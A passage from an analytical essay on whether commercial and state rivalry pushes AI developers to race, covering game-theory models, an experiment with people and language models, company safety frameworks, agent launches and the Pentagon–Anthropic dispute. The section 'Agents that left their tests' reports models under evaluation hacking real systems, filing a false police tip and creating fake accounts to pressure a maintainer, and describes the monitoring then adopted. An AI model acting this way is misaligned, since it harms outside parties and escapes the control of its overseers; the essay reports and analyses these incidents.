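Publishing everything would work much better, at least in theory. If every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them equally. Both forces would disappear, and the companies would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Real open-source releases are a long way from this. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. (Gan's model leaves the foreign rivals out.)

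Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and concludes that it won't slow the race. In the model, even if the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by raising the share used for research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The size of this response is doubtful, because the model's companies lose no revenue when they take computing power away from their customers. But audits would leave the reward for speed in place whatever the size of the response.

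The figures of 18 and 69 months depend on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months is itself an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as is the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then picks the value of κ that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the race Gan assumes, but it can't show that the contest is that strong.

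The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends on the same inputs. If the takeoff period at racing speed is 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on spending half their computing power on research.

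Delay helps in the model because safety research continues in the meantime, and this assumption matters more than any of these numbers. Without that research, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so the companies would not slow down either on their own or under a common rule. Gan's finding that rivals go faster than they would under a common rule is much more credible than the number of months.

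### Playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race of this kind into a two-player game. In each round, each player chooses either safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance that the game ends after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

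Players also earn a small amount each round. If both are safe, they get 1 unit each, and if both are unsafe, they get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

A player who makes unsafe choices risks a setback, which means losing everything they earned in the game. Only a winner, or players who tie, can suffer one. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

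Consider players who pick one option and stick to it for nine rounds. Two safe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. A safe player facing an unsafe one loses the race, but keeps 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If the maximum risk is p, an unsafe player expects

(1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − p) × 121.6 against a safe rival, and

(1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − p) × 68 against an unsafe rival.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a safe rival (playing safe earns 59) | Unsafe against an unsafe rival (playing safe earns 5.4) |
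|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Going unsafe is the better choice against a safe rival only if the maximum risk is below about 51%, but against an unsafe rival it is better up to about 92%. At 60%, each player therefore does best by matching the other. They would earn 59 instead of 27.2 if both were safe, but neither wants to be the only safe one. This is the same trap as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. At 10% there isn't really a trap, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones.

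Real players can mix safe and unsafe rounds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, this strategy has a setback risk of less than 7% and earns about 103 units on average. A player who always plays safe can therefore be exploited, but one who answers an unsafe round with one of their own can cancel the lead.

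Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people. After the opening round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

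The rival's previous move did seem to matter. In the simplest analysis that took past moves into account, the odds that a player would go unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that players match each other. However, the researchers found the pattern by exploring the data afterwards, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe. That effect applied when both players had just been safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis.

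The experiment also can't show that rivalry made people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Its setbacks don't affect a player who loses the race, whereas a disaster in the models above hurts everyone. In a variant of the game's theory where players can copy each other, staying half a step behind becomes the best strategy at 90%, but that would do little to protect a company from a catastrophe caused by its competitor.

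*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while each model's rate stayed within its own comparatively narrow range. Adding competitors didn't steadily increase risk-taking. In games with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

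Instructions had a far larger effect. Telling a model that it represented a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator worried about falling behind could therefore make an agent less cautious with a one-sentence instruction. It is less clear that the models were reasoning about the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the game only 22% of the time.

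### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues dispute the common objection that no country would stick to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two superpowers each either race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with ruinous results for both. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe.

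The result depends mostly on C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other keeps racing.

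If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because a state that cuts corners is less confident of winning.

Unlike the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, this model assumes that catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. In the older model, a disaster and a loss to a bitter enemy are both worth 0, so for a team that expects such a loss, any chance of a safe victory is worth the risk of disaster. If catastrophe is far worse than defeat, even a state that is about to lose has a reason to hold back.

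That seems the more reasonable assumption if losing control could mean human extinction. But the choice depends on what leaders believe, and they may think that the danger is small or that defeat would be nearly as bad. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the founding of AI safety institutes, and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. This evidence doesn't show that any government values avoiding catastrophe nine times as much as winning. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban.

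In the model, a state that is well ahead may prefer to pause, while the state behind races because it sees its only chance. In the large middle range, self-interest makes a moratorium possible but doesn't make it likely, because each side still has to trust the other, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms did.

### What the winner wins

Most of these models treat the prize as profit or as victory in a race. Roussel and colleagues come closest to modeling political control, since the losing state may have to submit to the winner, but even they don't consider how the winner would rule. This is a serious omission for the risk of concentrated control, because all the models count a race that ends safely as a success, even if the winner then uses its AI to dominate everyone else. They also assign no payoff to people outside the race.

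If the models included the risk that the winner ends up ruling the loser, they would probably make racing look worse. A disaster gives both rivals a reason to slow down because it hurts them both, but a rival's rule hurts only the loser, and the obvious way to avoid it is to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a larger β, meaning more harm from a rival's progress, lowers the first cutoff and doesn't change the second. The firms then fall into the trap at levels of risk where they would otherwise have raced willingly. Similarly, in Gan's model, the companies race as hard as the model allows if the prize grows from half to three-quarters of what is at stake.

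The models also treat each company or country as a single decision-maker, a limitation Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. If the prize is control, the person who decides whether to race may receive most of it, while the risk of disaster falls on the whole population. A head of government who would personally command the winning system could accept a gamble that most citizens would refuse, even without a rival.

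## How competition affects companies' decisions to deploy agents

A company may deploy an agent too early because it is racing its competitors, because it overestimated the agent, or because it gave in to impatient customers. Only the first reason supports premise 2. Competition could lead a company to release an agent earlier than it otherwise would, test it less, give it wider permissions (such as access to a user's email or bank card), or remove the people who check its work.

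### Telling competition from optimism and demand

Suppose a company plans to launch an agent in March but launches it in January. Competition is the likely reason if managers moved the date the week after a rival announced a similar product and testers had reported nothing new. An overoptimistic company would have launched early even without competitors. If demand was the reason, customers should have been asking for the product before the rival had one.

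Shorter testing is ambiguous evidence of competitive pressure, because automated tests can be both faster and better. The evidence would be stronger if a company skipped tests that were still finding faults, and did this mainly when a rival was about to launch. A company that was simply optimistic about its agent would skip tests it expected the agent to pass, whatever its rivals were doing.

Competition is hardest to distinguish from user demand as a reason for giving agents wider permissions, because agents need access to do what users ask. For example, an agent can't arrange a meeting without opening a calendar. Competition would be the better explanation if managers overruled their own security staff to match a rival's new feature, or turned on access that few users had chosen for themselves. Human review costs money, so even a monopolist has a reason to cut it. Cuts would suggest competition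 if a company kept its reviewers in markets where it had no rival and removed them where it did, even though the same agent made the same number of mistakes in both.

Most of this evidence is in internal messages that outsiders never see. Outsiders can test indirectly by checking whether the company would welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, since a company that hurries only because of its rivals should. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. This is weak evidence that Anthropic is moving faster than it would like, because a company risks little by calling for a pause that nobody expects to happen.

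### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to apply. All three frameworks include provisions about rival companies.

If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI argues that a rival's release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach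 to the most serious risks.

Critics immediately objected to the clause in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system (Fortune, 2025). The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement sets important conditions, including that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's and that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI's strictness now protects the public less, because many people it turns away can use the rival's model. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. But if some attackers would not have switched, the drop would increase overall risk and might break the second condition. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions are met. An internal safety group advises,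 but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it.

Google's rule has fewer conditions than OpenAI's. It appears in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), which dates from April and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). When Google decides whether it can release a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It may also accept security against theft that only matches what others apply to comparable models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Google's rule doesn't require the company to remain more careful than its competitor. Google justifies this by arguing that some safeguards lose much of their value to society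 unless the whole industry adopts them.

This reasoning about added risk can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose one of three companies drops a safeguard. The second drops it too, because its release now adds little risk, and then the third does the same. If the first company later considers restoring the safeguard, it can conclude by the same reasoning that doing so would achieve little, since the other two models are available without it.

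Anthropic made the largest change. The first version of its policy, in 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors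 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
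- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The commitment about leads closely resembles the race models, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The commitment about competitors' safety could do some good, because it gives rivals a reason to be careful and to prove it. Both commitments depend on knowing what is happening inside other companies, which Anthropic acknowledges it often won't know. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

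Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly because of competition and partly because it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake in itself.

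Even so, this is the clearest documentary evidence for premise 2. A company withdrew a safety promise and named competition as the reason, though it said the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the expectation of a race was enough to prompt the change. However, a company has an interest in blaming its rivals, since that sounds better than wanting to grow. None of the three documents establishes that a company has released a less safe model because of a competitor.

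### Faster releases and shorter tests

OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and therefore needed tests that "work well for a faster cadence". It planned to run automated tests on every model the framework covers and to add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to break the safeguards, when its safety group asked for them. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to technical progress, since new methods could produce new capabilities with less training. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company used this progress to release models more often instead of testing them for longer.

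Less frequent testing can also be an improvement, so a drop in the number of tests doesn't always mean that a company has become less cautious. In 2024 Anthropic changed the interval between its full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to a model to six, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

Staffing may be another sign, but the facts are disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

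OpenAI's safety rules fell behind its models. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest category of danger. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it said it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links that decision to Astra's results. Competition could cause this kind of lag, but so could an honest failure to predict how quickly the models would improve.

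### The contest between Dots and Muse

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work around the clock. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can also give it access to their own laptops. Most of the coverage, including *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026), presented Dots as a challenge to Meta's Muse, which was already on the market. These reports don't show why OpenAI chose the date. The launch took place at the company's annual developer conference, which gave it a reason to release Dots that week whatever Meta was doing.

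The day before, OpenAI had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Persistence also makes an agent worth buying, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage by waiting. The concerns did not delay Dots, which OpenAI launched on the older GPT-6 Astra. Any pressure from competing with Meta was not enough to make the company use the newer model.

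OpenAI also limited what Dots could do at first. During unrequested background research, an agent could read information but could not send messages or change anything in the user's apps. Purchases needed the user's approval, and users had to change their own passwords. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by early December Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager. Purchases made through a new payment feature still needed approval. OpenAI had also opened the service to users in Europe and to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously requiring a plan of at least $100 a month.

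Lower costs explain at least the wider audience fairly well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz that the first release was small because Dots used so much computing power and the company wanted to learn how people used them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two weeks before the expansion, OpenAI released a model that did the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI also needed the money. Forlini cites reports that it expected to burn through $45 billion during the year and was struggling to reach a funding target of $20 billion. It would therefore have wanted more subscribers even if Meta had not sold a similar product.

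Muse has had more visible failures. It gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. Meta had also tried using human contractors to handle some of Muse's calls, and one contractor made a racist remark. The company rolled the experiment back after employees raised privacy concerns. Using fewer people to handle an agent's work can therefore be the more cautious choice, and isn't always a sign that a company is racing. Muse came out before Dots, so Meta can't have been reacting to OpenAI's launch, although it may have hurried to be first.

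The safety frameworks offer little protection against failures such as a leaked address. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A leaked address falls far below that threshold, so decisions about an assistant's permissions depend mostly on ordinary law, the company's other policies and its fear of losing customers.

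### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several developers found that agents under test had acted on other people's real systems. OpenAI models in the company's research environment exploited systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests and described the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that the models were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google later confirmed intrusions by its models.

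Some of these actions went unnoticed for weeks. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools.

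Both companies then tightened their procedures. OpenAI now isolates risky work from the internet more strictly. For models above a certain capability, it also monitors all training and testing with tools. Automated detectors look for suspicious activity, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

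The incidents show that leading developers ran capable agents without reliable containment, and in some cases without noticing what the agents did, but not that competition was the reason. In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. That test also ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute sells no models and has no commercial rivals, yet it made the same kind of mistake, so inexperience with a new kind of agent may explain much of what happened at the companies.

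The case that competition influenced managers' decisions would be stronger if they had rejected better containment because it would delay a release. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which shows why managers might have been tempted to reject them.

### When companies slowed down

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*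 (2026).

These decisions refute the crude version of premise 2, that no company will slow down while its rivals keep going. OpenAI made its rules stricter even though it had a clause that could have let it relax them in some circumstances. The premise itself could still be true, because companies can stop for the worst dangers and still move faster than they would under a common rule.

The slowdown was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the company's highest category of danger, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was running the first Dots, a consumer product with access to people's accounts. That was a quick release for a model in this category, though the new safeguards may have justified it.

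Companies may slow down for reasons other than caution. When OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before their release. A company in that position might accept a short delay in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation.

Failures can also lose a company business. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly. Such blocking would reward careful companies if Amazon admitted well-behaved agents, but TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block OpenAI's and Google's agents too. Customers can leave a careless company more easily when it has competitors, so competition may sometimes make companies more careful. This works only for failures that customers notice and care about, and a subscriber loses nothing when an agent being tested sends a false tip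 to the police.

Permanent safety measures will be a better test of premise 2 than a two-week pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. At that rate, a company with 120 units of computing power that monitors all its agents would have 100 units left to run them, while a rival that monitors none could use all 120. A rule requiring every company to monitor its agents would remove that disadvantage. Without one, OpenAI has to keep spending computing power on monitoring after public attention has moved on, even if its rivals do not.

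## How rivalry between states affects military and government use

Nobody can impose a common rule on governments the way a government can on the companies in its territory. States that fear one another have to rely on their own strength or on promises that no court will enforce, so premise 2 should hold even more strongly for armed forces than for companies.

### The security dilemma

Arms races can happen even between states that don't want war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can see the new weapons but not the intention behind them, so it feels threatened and arms too. The first state is then less safe than before, despite the money it spent, because its neighbour is better armed.

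Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Agents seem to meet the second condition. A ministry may run agents that search its own power grid for software flaws so that engineers can repair them. The same agents could search a rival's grid for flaws to exploit, and a rival that learns about them can't know how they will be used. It is less clear whether agents make attack easier than defence, since they can help both to break into systems and to secure them.

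Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing towards AI more capable than people would make war more likely. One reason is that if a rival's systems can plan and launch an attack in minutes, a defender may let its own systems respond without waiting for a person. Each side can regard this as a precaution, but a false alarm could then start a battle that nobody ordered. Several governments have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to this, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

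Uncertainty about what software can do can also make war more likely. Satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't show what software is capable of, and even its developers measure that badly. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps show why this is dangerous. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both think their chances are even, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. Now suppose each trusts its own software and puts its chances at 65%. At least one of them must be wrong, but each expects 55 from a war, and no split of 100 can give 55 to both, so they may fight.

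Fear that a rival will gain a sudden lead can cause a war even if the two sides agree about their strength. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Their chances are even today, but both expect one state to have a 90% chance of winning next year. That state could then get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it would leave its rival 20 at most. The rival can expect 50 − 10 = 40 if it fights now. It would have no reason to attack if it could rely on a promise of more than 40 next year, but nothing would force the stronger state to keep that promise.

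Strategists worry most about a lead in AI that would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon doubts this would happen, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack. This is a good point about crises, but a government persuaded by Fearon would still have less reason to hurry.

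### A loop without numbers

Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (June 2026) turns similar reasoning into a diagram of causes and effects. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. One of its measures is the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources. A country that uses 10 units of computing power, 4 of them its own, scores 0.4. It may still be powerful, but foreigners could cut off the other 6 units.

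The core of the model is a loop:

1. A rival's AI power grows, and the government sees a greater threat.
2. The government puts more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers into AI.
3. After a delay, the country can run more agents and train newer models, which adds to its national power.
4. The rival sees a greater threat and responds in the same way, which leads back to the first step.

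Shortages slow the feedback loop. For example, a country may buy chips faster than it can build the power stations needed to run them. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect growth to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off, though foreign supplies would delay the slowdown.

Each state can also try to slow the other down by bombing or hacking data centres, putting economic pressure on suppliers, or stirring up local opposition to new building. Clancy and Naugle give the example of Iran, which deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. These events show that data centres are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons. Iran may not have been trying to win a contest over AI, though, since a country at war has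 other reasons to hit its enemies' businesses.

A qualitative model like this one can show how a race might sustain itself and where a state could intervene, but not how strong the links are. The same diagram can therefore describe a race that fades or one that escalates. Suppose one state raises its spending by $100 million. If each side answers every increase with one half as large, the increases in millions run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and soon become negligible. If each side answers with an increase 20% larger, they run 100, 120, 144 and keep growing until some resource runs out.

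The model is also not evidence that states will race, because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that agents will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition. They call this assumption debatable and plan a quantitative version of the model. The model covers resources but not precautions, so at most it explains why states would build faster, not whether they would test less.

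### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to make the United States dominant in military AI. He told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Governments rarely state the trade-off in premise 2 so openly. Hegseth also told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

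Anthropic would not accept the clause. The best account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the company and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

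Both limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude to do and can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

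The government's main reason was that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also feared Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

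On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the armed forces up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

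OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised the same concerns. One company's restraint achieved little, much as the formal race models would predict. It is less clear how much restraint the department shed by switching. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, but Amodei dismissed it in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

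The companies were not united, however. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Technology trade associations and retired senior officers also filed briefs supporting the company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue there covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do that. She also thought the government's conduct undermined its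 case. It had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin did not question the department's right to buy AI from other companies.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a 2018 supply chain law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. It found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views. The majority also thought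 that the president and the defence secretary were responsible for balancing the risks.

The government also had to explain why it hadn't simply stopped buying from Anthropic. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the department needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that declining to do business was the milder step Congress requires agencies to consider first.

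On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). By then the question had lost some of its practical importance. The BBC had reported in early October that the Pentagon no longer used Claude, which had helped it to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

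The dispute is weaker evidence about rivalry between states than it first appears. Hegseth's strategy explains why the department wanted AI quickly, but its argument with Anthropic was mostly about who decides, and officials could have made the same argument if no other country had any AI. Competition between suppliers mattered more, because the department could drop Anthropic only when other companies were ready to take its place.

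The case is more relevant to control, because a supplier's contract terms are one of the few outside limits on how officials use agents, and the department removed these two by changing suppliers. Hegseth argues that the limits were themselves unaccountable power, because "unelected tech executives" had set them. He has a point, although Congress could settle it by writing its own limits into law.

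### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

In Ukraine, the pressure to automate drones came from radio jamming. Pilots steer small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, often in the last few hundred metres, and the drone misses or crashes. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and software on the drone follows the target's image for the rest of the flight. The pilot still decides what to attack, but cannot change course or call off the attack once the link is lost.

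Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without the software (1 ÷ 0.15) and between one and two with it (1 ÷ 0.75).

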